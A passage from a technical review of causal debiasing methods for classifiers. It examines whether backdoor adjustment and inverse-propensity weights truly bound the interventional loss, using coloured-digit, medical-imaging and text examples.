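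Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested the maximum-margin explanation on benchmarks with spurious attributes. Last-layer retraining trains a whole network, then refits only its final linear layer on held-out data. They had expected this to help because the new layer would approach the maximum-margin solution. But the layer had not converged to that solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

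Retraining brought significant gains over ordinary training only when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the original training data. Weighting the examples can provide that balance. One successful method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each example a weight that falls exponentially with the probability the first network assigned to the correct label. These weights are closely related to those of Do and colleagues, and Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success to implicit balancing of the groups.

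The final layer often has too few useful inputs to separate the held-out data, so weights can affect even its fully trained solution. Stromberg and colleagues calculated which weights work best there, for two classes with Gaussian features and squared loss. With unlimited data, the rare class should get a weight equal to the ratio of the class frequencies. With d inputs and n examples, equal accuracy on both classes requires

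π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · (d/n) / (2π₊ − d/n),

where π₊ and π₋ are the frequencies of the rare and common classes. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per input, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. Once d/n reaches 2π₊, no finite weight equalises the two accuracies. If the same holds for groups defined by a bias attribute, exact inverse propensities may be too small for limited data.

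By late 2026, theory and experiments both show that fixed weights lose their influence in separable linear problems as training continues, though they can help earlier on. There is no comparable theory of how long inverse propensity weights keep their effect in a deep network that has learned a spurious attribute. The timing could matter a great deal for the method of Do and colleagues, which uses annealing to phase in the full weights. A network that fits all its training images before the weights have risen may gain little from them. Choosing when to stop training also usually requires validation images labeled with the bias attribute.

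## Whether the spurious attribute is a confounder

Only one of the three explanations for the weights, the causal one, requires background colour to be a confounder. Colour would have to influence the digit's shape, as stone size influenced the choice of treatment, and also influence the label by a route other than shape. Do and colleagues treat colour as a confounder and mention the assumptions of unconfoundedness and positivity in a single clause. Neither assumption is obviously true of images or text.

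### When labels depend only on shape

Suppose, as in the perception tasks of Puli and colleagues, that colour makes no difference to the label once the shape is known. The backdoor formula then reduces to

p(y | do(u)) = Σ_b p(y | u, b) p(b) = p(y | u) Σ_b p(b) = p(y | u),

because the probabilities p(b) add up to one. This short derivation is not in the paper by Do and colleagues. It means that the interventional distribution is just the ordinary conditional one, so there is nothing to adjust. Adjustment changes the answer only if the same shape gets different labels on different backgrounds, as the same treatment had different success rates on small and large stones.

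If annotators label the coloured digits correctly, every zero has the label "zero", whether the colour is red or green. Both p(y | u) and p(y | do(u)) are then 1 for the correct label. If annotators mislabel 1% of the images regardless of colour, both are 0.99. Colour still predicts the label very well, but only because it predicts the shape.

Whether such a dataset is biased depends on the definition. Under the criterion Do and colleagues use, p(u | b) ≠ p(u), it is severely biased. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call a medical dataset unbiased if the features that reflect a patient's group add no information about the label beyond what the disease features provide. By that definition, the correctly labelled digits are unbiased, and a classifier that fails on them has learned badly.

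If anything, the shape is the confounder here. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this point about photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. A bird's characteristics affect both where it lives and which group it belongs to, so they are a common cause of the background and the label. Among the coloured digits, 99% of red images are labelled "zero", but repainting every image red would leave half the labels at "zero". Adjusting for shape gives the correct figure of one half. The survey notes that some machine learning papers use "confounder" to mean a shortcut feature, and recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning.

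### Ways in which colour could still matter

Defenders of the causal account can reply that their bound concerns the classifier's predictions, which do vary with colour. A classifier that uses colour alone, for example, gives the correct label an average probability of 0.98 on zeros in the training data, where nearly all zeros are red. If zeros were split equally between the two colours, the average would be 0.5. The gap reflects the classifier's reliance on colour. Unconfoundedness is also easy to satisfy, because the program computes its prediction from the image alone. But colour here affects only the program's predictions, which would change if someone repainted the digits. This does not make colour a cause of the recorded labels.

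An object's surroundings may also influence annotators. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, suggest that people might use the background colour when a digit is too blurry to read, in which case colour would directly affect the label. Suppose annotators label every red zero correctly but call 10% of the green zeros "one", because ones are usually green. If 1% of the zeros in the training data are green, a zero has the correct label with probability 0.999. Backdoor adjustment weights the two colours equally and gives 0.95, which is further from the true value of 1. The formula correctly estimates the effect of shape on the recorded label, but some of the recorded labels are wrong.

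Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe a medical example in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another. An image classifier can use traces left by the scanner to recognise where an image was taken, and so learn where the labels tend to be wrong. Correcting this statistically requires strong assumptions about the errors, so Jones and colleagues suggest relabelling the data using a consistent policy.

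### One dataset, four causal graphs

The correlation between colour and label could also come from a hidden common cause, or arise in some other way. Jones and Glocker point out that opposing causal models can always be constructed that fit the same dataset equally well. An invented dataset of 20,000 images shows how much the choice of model matters. The label agrees with the shape in 99% of the images and with the colour in 99%.

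| Shape and colour | Labelled "zero" | Labelled "one" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on red | 9,801 | 1 |
| 0 on green | 99 | 99 |
| 1 on red | 99 | 99 |
| 1 on green | 1 | 9,801 |

Of the images that show a one, 99% have the label "one". The share is 50% among the red images and 99.99% among the green ones. Because the two colours are equally common overall, backdoor adjustment averages these shares to 75%. The next table shows the true probability of the label "one" when the shape is set to a one, under four explanations of how the counts arose. The calculation is not from any of these papers.

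| Source of the correlation | True probability | Is adjusting for colour right? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour affects both shape and label | 0.75 | Yes |
| Hidden causes link colour to shape and, separately, colour to label | 0.99 | No |
| The label causes the shape and is correlated with colour | 0.50 | No |
| Shape determines the label, and collectors kept mostly images whose label matched the colour | 0.99 | No |

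**Colour affects both.** Adjustment is right here, but it is hard to see how a background could change the shape of a digit. Medicine has more plausible cases, such as the diagnosis of osteoporosis from CT scans, which Jones and colleagues discuss. Age affects how common the disease is, and doctors also consider age when choosing between diagnoses, so patients with the same disease features may get different labels. Age is then a common cause of the features and the label. Yet Jones and colleagues regard this use of age as fair. A classifier meant for hospitals with the same diagnostic practice should probably use age too, so adjustment would be the wrong way to build it, even though it would estimate the causal effect correctly.

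**Hidden causes.** Colour is now a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. The causes of a collider can be independent in the whole population but correlated among cases where the collider has the same value. Shape and label are connected here by the path

shape ← hidden cause → colour ← hidden cause → label,

which is blocked as long as nobody adjusts for colour. Comparing images of the same colour opens the path and creates a spurious association. The ordinary conditional probability, 0.99, is already correct.

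Qin and colleagues analyse a graph of this kind, in which shape and colour both derive from the image data. They agree that adjusting for colour would be a mistake under this graph, but they reject the graph because ordinary training fails on biased coloured digits. They reason that training should succeed if nothing confounded shape and label. But training can fail without such confounding, because it uses the whole image, and colour predicts the label whether or not shape and label are confounded.

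In the graph that Qin and colleagues use instead, shape, colour and label all feed into the representation the network learns, and the analysis holds that representation fixed. This opens a path from shape through colour to the label, which adjusting for colour closes. The resulting weights, 1/p(u | b), are the same as those of Do and colleagues. But the graph also has an arrow directly from shape to the representation, so holding the representation fixed links shape and label directly. By the usual rules for causal graphs, adjusting for colour cannot remove that link.

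**The label causes the shape.** Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, test the direction of the arrow by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. It might have been if a dermatologist judged a skin lesion by eye, but not if the label came from a biopsy, because the pathologist examines the tissue. The disease causes both the biopsy result and the lesion's appearance.

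When the label y causes u, setting u does not change y, so p(y | do(u)) = p(y). In the digit example, this probability is 0.50 for every shape. A classifier that matched the true interventional distribution would ignore the lesion and output the base rate of cancer. The balanced distribution is a much better target in this case, and Makar and colleagues derive it from a graph with the arrow in this direction.

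The test does not always have a clear answer. Castro and colleagues note that a radiology report may reflect the image as well as blood tests and other results the radiologist had seen.

Sometimes the correlation exists only in the dataset, because of how people selected the data. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) imagine a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in the dataset. Biopsy data have a similar problem, because doctors only refer patients whose lesions look suspicious.

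For the digits, suppose that colour and shape are independent in the world and that annotators mislabel 1% of images. Collectors then keep every image whose label matches its colour, and one in 99 of the others. The resulting dataset has the proportions in the table of counts. The selection removes most of the correctly labelled green zeros but keeps all those mislabelled as ones, so half of the remaining green zeros have the wrong label. Backdoor adjustment takes p(y | u, b) as given, but the selection has distorted it. If the collectors had selected images only by shape and colour, p(y | u, b) would be intact and the same for both colours, so there would again be nothing to adjust.

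### Why the same remedy cannot fit every graph

Veitch and colleagues show that the graph also matters for methods that do not use backdoor adjustment. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing the bias attribute, with everything else left alone, would never change its prediction. Nobody can observe both versions of the same example, so they derive conditions that ordinary data can test. Their theorem covers three cases:

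- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's rating shapes the review, the predictions must be independent of b among examples with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden common cause links b and y, the predictions must be independent of b outright.
- If the text causes the label and selection created the link, the predictions must again be independent of b given the label, provided the association is purely spurious.

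The conditions are generally incompatible. In the 20,000 images, a classifier that outputs the shape satisfies the condition for labels that cause their inputs, since colour and shape are independent given the label. It fails the condition for a hidden common cause, because 98% of red images show zeros. Making its predictions independent of colour would discard information about shape. Veitch and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty according to the causal structure, which the analyst has to know from another source.

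Jones and colleagues sort dataset bias in medical images into disparities of prevalence, presentation and annotation. For each, they give a fair and an unfair example that cannot be told apart from the data alone. Alzheimer's disease is more prevalent in older patients, so a classifier for brain scans should use age. If racial groups differ in their access to dermatology clinics, race may be correlated with skin disease in the clinics' data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Resampling can be sound for an unfair difference in prevalence, but it does not fix inconsistent labels. Jones and colleagues consider it unclear whether any method other than collecting better data can correct unfair differences in how a disease presents.

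### Confounders that nobody recorded

Even when b is a confounder, it may not be the only one. A hospital can influence which patients get a scan, what marks appear on the image and how staff record the diagnosis. The marks may be the only sign of the hospital in the image. Do and colleagues allow b to stand for many attributes, but all of them must be visible in x. Adjusting for the marks removes the hospital's influence only to the extent that the marks identify the hospital.

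Papers on images and text handle this problem differently. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) assumes that the confounders can be observed and grouped, then approximates the adjustment by random sampling. *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021) says that controlling for every unobserved confounder is impossible and uses substitutes. In *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude that backdoor adjustment cannot be used when the confounder is hidden. They instead adjust through a mediator, which is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. This requires another strong assumption, that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

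Predicting the missing confounder introduces new errors. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) uses one classifier to predict each person's gender, then adjusts for the prediction. The predictions correlate less strongly with the label than the true values do, a problem called attenuation bias, so the adjustment gives gender too small a coefficient and leaves too much of its influence in the words. When 20% of the gender labels were wrong, the adjusted classifier's F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with 0.028 when the labels were correct.

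Their remedy first estimates the true correlation r from the observed correlation r′:

r = r′ √(1 + V_e / V_b),

where V_e is the variance of the errors and V_b the variance of the confounder. The method then changes some of the guesses so that their correlation with the label matches this estimate.

The same problem affects weights. Suppose someone records the wrong colour for a random 10% of the digits in the original example. Among images recorded as red, the share of ones rises from 1% to 10.8%, because most of the ones recorded as red are actually green. The weight of a one recorded as red falls from 100 to about 9. The weights balance the recorded colours but leave the actual colours almost as unbalanced as before. By a calculation not in the paper, about 96% of the weighted zeros are still truly red, compared with 99% before weighting.

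An estimated confounder can also include information that should not be adjusted for. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) warns that if the confounder set wrongly includes a mediator, adjustment removes part of the effect it should preserve. The "confounder dictionary" of Pereira and colleagues posed a similar risk because one of its clusters turned out to contain only tumours.

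### Missing combinations

If every zero is red and every one is green, p(y | u, b) is undefined for a green zero, so the backdoor formula cannot be applied. This problem doesn't show up in the estimated weights, because a biased classifier that has learned the colours assigns every recorded label a probability near one. Every example then gets a weight near one, and the final classifier is trained much as it would be without weights.

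The formula remains valid when some combinations are rare, but its estimates become unreliable. A standard measure of effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For 10,000 of the coloured digits with their exact weights, this gives about 400, so a weighted average over those images is roughly as precise as a plain average over 400. The cap that Do and colleagues place on their weights reduces the variance of the estimates, but a cap below 100 would leave the conflicting images underweighted.

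No two backgrounds in real photographs are identical, so each exact background occurs with only one object. Positivity therefore fails everywhere unless someone groups the backgrounds into types such as land and water. The grouping then becomes part of the assumption, because the adjustment does not account for differences within a group.

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, address datasets in which some combinations never occur. They note that methods such as Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure need some conflicting examples. Their method instead uses pairs of images that differ only in the bias attribute, such as the same digit in two colours, often for less than 3% of the training data. At each step, the network first updates its parameters so that it reaches its predictions in more similar ways for the two images in each pair. It then learns from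 the ordinary labels, taking smaller steps if its predictions still differ on too many pairs.

The pairs add information that the original dataset lacks about which attribute should not matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) cites a proof that generalizing to new distributions is impossible without some kind of auxiliary information, because the data alone do not distinguish spurious features from causal ones.

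### Setting a shape, a hair colour or a sentiment

Even with complete data, p(y | do(u)) has a definite value only if it is clear what setting u involves. It is clear when a surgeon chooses between two operations, but "set the shape to zero" covers thousands of pen strokes, some of which annotators might read as a six. The probability of the label "zero" therefore depends on which strokes the intervention would produce.

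A person's hair colour could change through dye or through editing the photograph. Dye would also change the label given by someone standing nearby, while an edit would affect only labels based on the picture and might leave dark eyebrows under blond hair. An annotator who also looks at the eyebrows could respond differently to the two interventions. The consistency assumption behind the interventional loss does not account for such differences.

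The problem is harder for text because there are different ways to intervene on an attribute such as sentiment. Veitch and colleagues consider changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" in a product review. They also observe that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. Swapping one word doesn't change the review's length, but changing the reviewer's opinion may, so the two interventions can have different effects on helpfulness votes. Ren and colleagues face a related problem with queries to a language model. They observe that a query is fixed and cannot be manipulated like a treatment with two values, so they modify their adjustment formula.

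Interventions on the bias attribute are often easier to define. Gui and Ji use a language model to find the events in a reasoning problem, such as an alarm being set, and replace them with randomly chosen capital letters. In their graph, a problem's logical structure determines the answer, while the structure and the irrelevant events together determine the wording. They later add a hidden confounder to represent associations learned in pre-training. The method depends little on which version is right, because random letters cannot be correlated with the answer. Language models with about three billion parameters, fine-tuned this way on only 100 examples, could outperform larger models.

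In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) intervene inside the network. Their graph has a hidden common cause of background and label, and they split the network's class scores into a part due to each. They intervene on the background's part, whereas Do and colleagues would intervene on the class attribute. In practice, a small auxiliary network learns how to adjust the scores by training on images in which the researchers have replaced either the object or the background, so knowledge of what should matter again comes from edited images.

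### Recovering the two attributes from the image

Backdoor adjustment on b also assumes that we can tell u and b apart. Liu and colleagues explain that the causal feature behind an image is unobserved, so adjustment-based methods implicitly redefine it as information decoded from the image. This makes the formula usable, but the decoded features may not match the real ones. Jones and Glocker note that, without fairly strong assumptions, nobody can prove that a method identifies the true disease features.

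How easily a network can recover b varies greatly. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patients' characteristics from medical images. The AUC for sex was only 0.64 with retinal photographs but 0.99 with one set of chest X-rays. Adjustment can change a prediction only to the extent that the image contains information about b. An ordinary prediction already averages over b, with weights p(b | x). If the image contains no information about b, these equal the weights p(b) used in the adjusted prediction, so the two predictions are the same.

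An experiment by Jones and Glocker supports this. They changed the labels of 25% of the sick patients in one group to "healthy" and measured how much accuracy fell on correctly labelled data. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Where the group was easier to recognise, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled patients, apparently because the network had learned a separate rule for them.

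*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) tries to separate disease features from artefacts in skin images without any labels for the artefacts. It assumes that the two are independent and penalises the network for any information that its two sets of features share. But the bias it is meant to remove is a correlation between them. In the coloured digits, where 99% of red images are zeros, features that perfectly captured shape and features that perfectly captured colour would share about 0.92 bits of information out of a possible 1, so the penalty would push a network away from the correct separation.

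The paper also uses two different causal graphs. It first attributes the problem to selection bias, which it says creates the backdoor path Y ← S → X, where S is the artefacts, X the image and Y the diagnosis. That would make S a common cause of X and Y. When it introduces the adjustment, it instead calls S → X → Y the backdoor path. But this graph has no backdoor path from X to Y, because the only path between them is an arrow out of X. If artefacts affect the diagnosis only through the image, then p(y | do(x)) equals p(y | x), and no adjustment is needed.

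Setting the whole image, as do(X) requires, would also set its artefacts, but the formula for the interventional likelihood keeps the disease features fixed and averages over artefacts from other images. That is closer to an intervention on the disease features alone. On a dataset of about 10,000 skin images, leaving out the averaging lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) from 80.5% to 77.0%. But the network would perform the same computation whichever causal graph was correct, so the benefit of averaging is not evidence that the artefacts are confounders.

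## Whether the upper bound justifies the weights

The weighted loss can be smaller than the interventional loss even when colour is a confounder and unconfoundedness and positivity both hold. Do and colleagues intend their derivation for this case, where it should rule that out. The weighted loss is never smaller when the label depends on shape alone, but then there is no confounding to remove. Even then, the classifier with the lowest weighted loss may not have the lowest interventional loss.

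The version that Do and colleagues published at the ECAI 2024 conference has the same equations as the preprint, so these problems affect both. The calculations below do not come from the papers unless a sentence names a source.

### The missing indicator

The backdoor formula deals with one value of u at a time. Its inverse-weighted form,

p(y | do(u)) = Σ_b p(u, b, y) / p(u | b),

sums over backgrounds only. The next line of the derivation replaces this sum with an average over p(u, b), which also runs over every value of u. That average equals

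Σ_{u′} Σ_b p(b) p(y | u′, b) = Σ_{u′} p(y | do(u′)).

In the kidney stone example, it would add surgery's 83.3% success rate to PCNL's 77.9% and give a success rate of 161%.

Standard estimators, such as the one in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026), use the indicator to separate the treatment groups. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) is closer to Do and colleagues' method because it weights a classifier's predicted probabilities, but it too averages separately within each group.

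Omitting the indicator also affects the losses. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on both colours. For a zero with the label "zero", the loss averaged over colours is 0.105. Without the indicator, the weighted average also includes the loss for calling a one "zero", which is −log 0.1, or 2.303. The total is 2.41, and for a perfect classifier it would be infinite. The final weighted loss avoids this by pairing each shape with its own label, so it does not follow from the line before it.

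To correct the step, one restores the indicator and then averages over shapes according to their frequencies. For any quantity f that depends on u and b,

Σ_u p(u) Σ_b p(b) f(u, b) = E_n[ f(u_n, b_n) · p(u_n) / p(u_n | b_n) ].

The correct weights are therefore the stabilized ones, p(u)/p(u | b). *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) uses such weights for actions and rewards, and shows that the conditional distribution in the reweighted data matches the backdoor formula.

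Since p(u) is at most one, the weights 1/p(u | b) are at least as large as the stabilized weights, and any bound they give is looser. With two equally common digits, the weighted loss is twice the interventional loss. A classifier that gives the correct label probability 0.9 on both colours has an interventional loss of 0.105 and a weighted loss of 0.211, although its predictions do not depend on colour.

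When the classes differ in size, the choice of weights can change which classifier has the lower loss. Suppose 90% of the digits are zeros and the rest are ones. With the two colours counted equally, one classifier has an average loss of 0.1 on zeros and 1.0 on ones, while another has 0.3 on both. The stabilized weights give losses of 0.19 and 0.30, so the first classifier is better. The weights 1/p(u | b) count both digits equally and give 1.1 and 0.6, so the second is better. Those weights suit a test set in which all classes are equally common.

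Do and colleagues rescale the weights to keep training stable. With a cap of 100, this divides every weight by ten, and the weighted loss of the classifier that uses only colour falls from 4.62 to 0.46. That is below the classifier's interventional loss of 0.693, so the rescaled loss is no longer an upper bound on it. But a constant factor does not move the minimum, so the rescaling is harmless if the bound is taken to hold up to a constant factor.

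### Labels paired with their own backgrounds

A more serious problem appears when the derivation moves from a single shape and label to an average over the training data. For each example, the interventional loss takes the recorded shape and label and averages the prediction over all backgrounds. Jensen's inequality then gives

E_n[ −log p_θ(y_n | do(u_n)) ] ≤ Σ_{u,y} p(u) p(y | u) Σ_b p(b) [ −log p_θ(y | u, b) ].

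On the right, the background is independent of both the shape and the label. The weighted loss, with stabilized weights, is

Σ_{u,b} p(u) p(b) Σ_y p(y | u, b) [ −log p_θ(y | u, b) ].

The weights have made the background independent of the shape, but the label still depends on the background it came with. The first expression contains p(y | u) where the second contains p(y | u, b). The two expressions agree for every classifier only if

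p(y | u, b) = p(y | u),

which means that colour makes no difference to the label once the shape is known. Under that condition, p(y | do(u)) is just p(y | u).

Do and colleagues use a single draw of the background. One draw is enough for an unbiased estimate, but it has to come from p(b) independently of the label. The background b_n came with the label y_n, and dividing by p(u_n | b_n) does not remove the dependence between them.

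The inequality fails in a simple example. Half the images are red and half are green. As before, 99% of red images show zeros and 99% of green images show ones. The annotators ignore the shape and write "zero" on red images and "one" on green images 99% of the time, and the opposite label otherwise. Both assumptions hold, because every shape occurs on every colour and nothing except colour links shape to label. The classifier is exact, so p_θ(y | u, b) equals the true p(y | u, b).

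For any shape, the classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99 on one colour and 0.01 on the other. These average 0.5, so the interventional loss is 0.693. In the data, the labels nearly always match the colours, and the exact classifier's average loss is 0.056. Because this average is the same for every combination of shape and colour, the stabilized weights leave it at 0.056 and the weights 1/p(u | b) double it to 0.112. Both weighted losses are below 0.693, so neither is an upper bound on the interventional loss.

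The inequality also fails with less extreme labels. With stabilized weights, it fails for the exact classifier in this example whenever the labels follow the colour more often than chance. With the weights 1/p(u | b), it fails once they follow the colour more than about 89% of the time. The second threshold is higher only because of the factor of two for the two shapes.

### Redrawing the background

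One can repair the bound by taking each shape and label from the data and drawing a new background b′ from p(b). The average of

−log p_θ(y_n | u_n, b′)

is then the right-hand side of Jensen's inequality, whatever the labels depend on. In the example, the new colour disagrees with the label half the time, so this average is 2.31, safely above 0.693. No weights are necessary.

The classifier needs to see images that are not in the dataset, and these can be difficult to produce. A program can recolor a digit, but putting a photographed bird on a new background requires editing or a generative model, and the edit must leave the bird unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues produce such images with style transfer. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) generates counterfactual images to reduce confounding and tests the method on variants of MNIST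 and on the celebrity photographs in CelebA.

Averaging the probabilities over several draws before taking the logarithm can make the bound tighter. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) derives such bounds for classifiers trained on altered images. It distinguishes them from an average of separate losses, which is a less noisy estimate of the same loose bound. In the example above, the expected value is 2.31 with one draw, 1.50 with two and 0.96 with four, and it approaches 0.693 as draws are added. Nguyen and colleagues use a loss close to this multi-draw bound. They tried one to four styles per image on PACS, and accuracy often rose with the number of styles when they picked the styles at random.

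Weights can also repair the bound if the dataset records u and b. They have to make the background independent of the shape and the label together, which requires

p(u_n, y_n) / p(u_n, y_n | b_n).

Positivity then requires every combination of shape and label to occur on every background. If the label depends only on the shape, these weights reduce to p(u)/p(u | b). If the shape depends on the label but not on the background, as in the graph of Makar and colleagues, they reduce to p(y)/p(y | b).

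Do and colleagues introduce 1/p(y | b) only as an approximation to 1/p(u | b), yet under Makar and colleagues' graph, these approximate weights give a valid bound on the interventional loss even when labels are uncertain. In the example with inattentive annotators, the weighted loss is 4.62, which is also above 0.693. But under that graph, setting the shape would not change the label, so minimizing the bound would not bring the classifier closer to a true causal effect.

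*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) compares reweighting with augmentation, which adds altered inputs, on text that includes clinical notes. When the label and the spurious attribute are highly correlated, reweighting can require many more examples to find the right classifier. Augmentation avoids this problem, but its success depends on how closely the generated texts match the true counterfactuals.

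### The minimum of the interventional loss

Even with a valid bound, there remains the question of whether the interventional loss is worth minimising. Let

q_θ(y | u) = Σ_b p(b) p_θ(y | u, b)

be the classifier's prediction averaged over backgrounds. The interventional loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of q_θ on the recorded pairs of shape and label. The recorded background b_n does not appear in it. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction matches the data, so the minimum is at

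q_θ(y | u) = p(y | u).

This is the observed association between shape and label, which differs from p(y | do(u)) under confounding. A flexible classifier trained on the interventional loss would therefore learn the confounded association.

In the example of the inattentive annotators, shape has no effect on the labels, but 98% of the labels match the shape because both tend to match the colour. The table compares the exact classifier with one that predicts the label from shape alone and gives the matching label a probability of 0.98.

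| Classifier | Interventional loss | Weighted loss, with 1/p(u given b) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, which predicts from colour | 0.693 | 0.112 |
| Predicts from shape | 0.097 | 3.94 |

The interventional loss is much lower for the classifier that treats a spurious association as an effect. On the kidney stone records, minimising this loss would give the unadjusted success rate for surgery, 78.0%, instead of the adjusted rate, 83.3%.

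Nguyen and colleagues justify the loss with the consistency assumption. Even if this assumption holds for every example, the examples that received a treatment can differ from the rest of the population, just as the surgery patients had larger stones, and an average over them reflects that difference.

*High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (2023) reports the same problem for a related objective. Training all parts of the model together made it estimate p(y | x) instead of p(y | do(x)). The prior and the decoder have to stay fixed for the adjustment to work. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, also train on a bound for the interventional log-likelihood at the observed treatments, but they call it a surrogate and do not treat the fitted model as the only correct one. They vary an additional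 term in the loss to produce several image generators that fit the data about equally well but make different predictions about interventions.

When b is recorded, there are sound ways to estimate p(y | do(u)). One is to fit p(y | u, b) with the ordinary loss and then average over b, as Landeiro and Culotta do with text. Another is to train a model that takes only u as input, weighting each example by p(u)/p(u | b). The model's best prediction is then p(y | do(u)).

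The classifier of Do and colleagues takes the whole image as input, so with the weights 1/p(u | b) its best prediction is p(y | u, b). Averaging this over b gives the correct interventional distribution. Under confounding, minimising the weighted loss is therefore a better way to estimate p(y | do(u)) than minimising the loss it is supposed to bound. This advantage doesn't come from the weights, since the same prediction also minimises the unweighted loss.

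### The gap between the two losses

In most benchmarks for dataset bias, the class attribute determines the label, so these problems do not arise. The inequality holds, and its right-hand side with stabilized weights is the classifier's loss on the balanced distribution. The remaining question is how much we can infer about the interventional loss from a low balanced loss, and vice versa.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, give an exact formula for a similar gap. They study ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are averaged, and compare the average loss of the members with the loss of the average prediction. One classifier looking at the same shape on different backgrounds has the same mathematical form. If p̄ is its average probability for the correct label, the gap is

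Σ_b p(b) log [ p̄ / p_θ(y | u, b) ].

Jeffares and colleagues call this quantity the diversity of the predictions. For the classifier that uses colour alone, p̄ is 0.5 and the gap is

½ log(0.5/0.99) + ½ log(0.5/0.01) = 1.61.

This is the difference between its balanced loss of 2.31 and its interventional loss of 0.693.

The balanced loss is thus the interventional loss plus the gap. Training can lower this sum by shrinking the gap while the interventional loss stays the same or rises. Minimising the upper bound therefore does not guarantee that the method learns the causal relationship between u and y, contrary to what Do and colleagues say.

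The two losses share a minimum if the classifier can reach zero loss. An average of probabilities is one only if every probability is one, so a classifier with zero interventional loss must give the correct label probability one on every background. The minima can differ when the classifier can't reach zero loss, for instance because the labels are noisy, the network is too small or training stops early.

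When labels are noisy, a classifier can minimise the interventional loss and still depend on colour. Suppose annotators mislabel 30% of the digits regardless of colour. One classifier gives the label that matches the shape a probability of 0.70 on both colours. Another gives it 0.95 on aligned images and 0.45 on conflicting ones. Both average 0.70 across the two groups, so both reach the lowest possible interventional loss, 0.611. The first also reaches the minimum balanced loss, 0.611, while the second has a balanced loss of 0.836.

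The more backgrounds there are, the less the interventional loss penalises a confident error on one of them. Suppose there are ten equally common colours, and a classifier gives the correct label probability 0 on one colour and 1 on the other nine. Its interventional loss is only 0.105, although its balanced loss is infinite.

### Choosing between two classifiers

The losses can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose shape determines the label and there are two equally common colours. Classifier A assigns the correct label a probability of 1 on aligned images and 0.45 on conflicting ones. Classifier B assigns it 0.70 on both.

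| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label, aligned | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the correct label, conflicting | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Average over the two colours | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| Interventional loss | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Balanced loss | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary loss, with 99% of images aligned | 0.008 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy on balanced data | 50% | 100% |

A has the lower interventional loss even though it gets every conflicting image wrong. B gets every image right and has the lower balanced loss. Moving from A to B during training would lower the upper bound from 0.40 to 0.36 but raise the interventional loss from 0.32 to 0.36.

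Which classifier is better depends on how it will make predictions. A system could generate versions of each new image on both backgrounds and average the classifier's predictions. Using A, it would always give the correct label a probability of 0.725, slightly more than the 0.70 it would give using B. The interventional loss is the loss of such a system. Do and colleagues instead classify each image once, on its original background, so they never use A's better average. The balanced loss is therefore the relevant one for their purpose.

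This helps explain why, in earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, interventional training brought almost no improvement until they also averaged predictions at test time. They had trained their classifier to be accurate on average, but a single prediction could still depend on style.

Training on the averaged prediction may not work best, even for a system that averages predictions at test time. Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of eight kinds of network on ImageNet, and for every kind, training the members separately worked better than training them on a joint loss. Ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. The joint loss allowed members to shift their predictions in opposite directions without changing the average, and the resulting diversity did not carry over to new images.

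An ensemble contains several networks, whereas a debiased classifier is one network that sees several backgrounds. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, ran an experiment closer to the debiased classifier. They showed a single network several randomly cropped and flipped versions of each training image. In one condition, they averaged the losses for the versions, which corresponds to the balanced loss. In another, they averaged the probabilities and then computed one loss, which corresponds to the interventional loss.

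| Dataset and network | One version per image | Averaging losses | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 74.1% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| ImageNet, NF-ResNet-101 | 78.2% | 79.3% | 76.6% |

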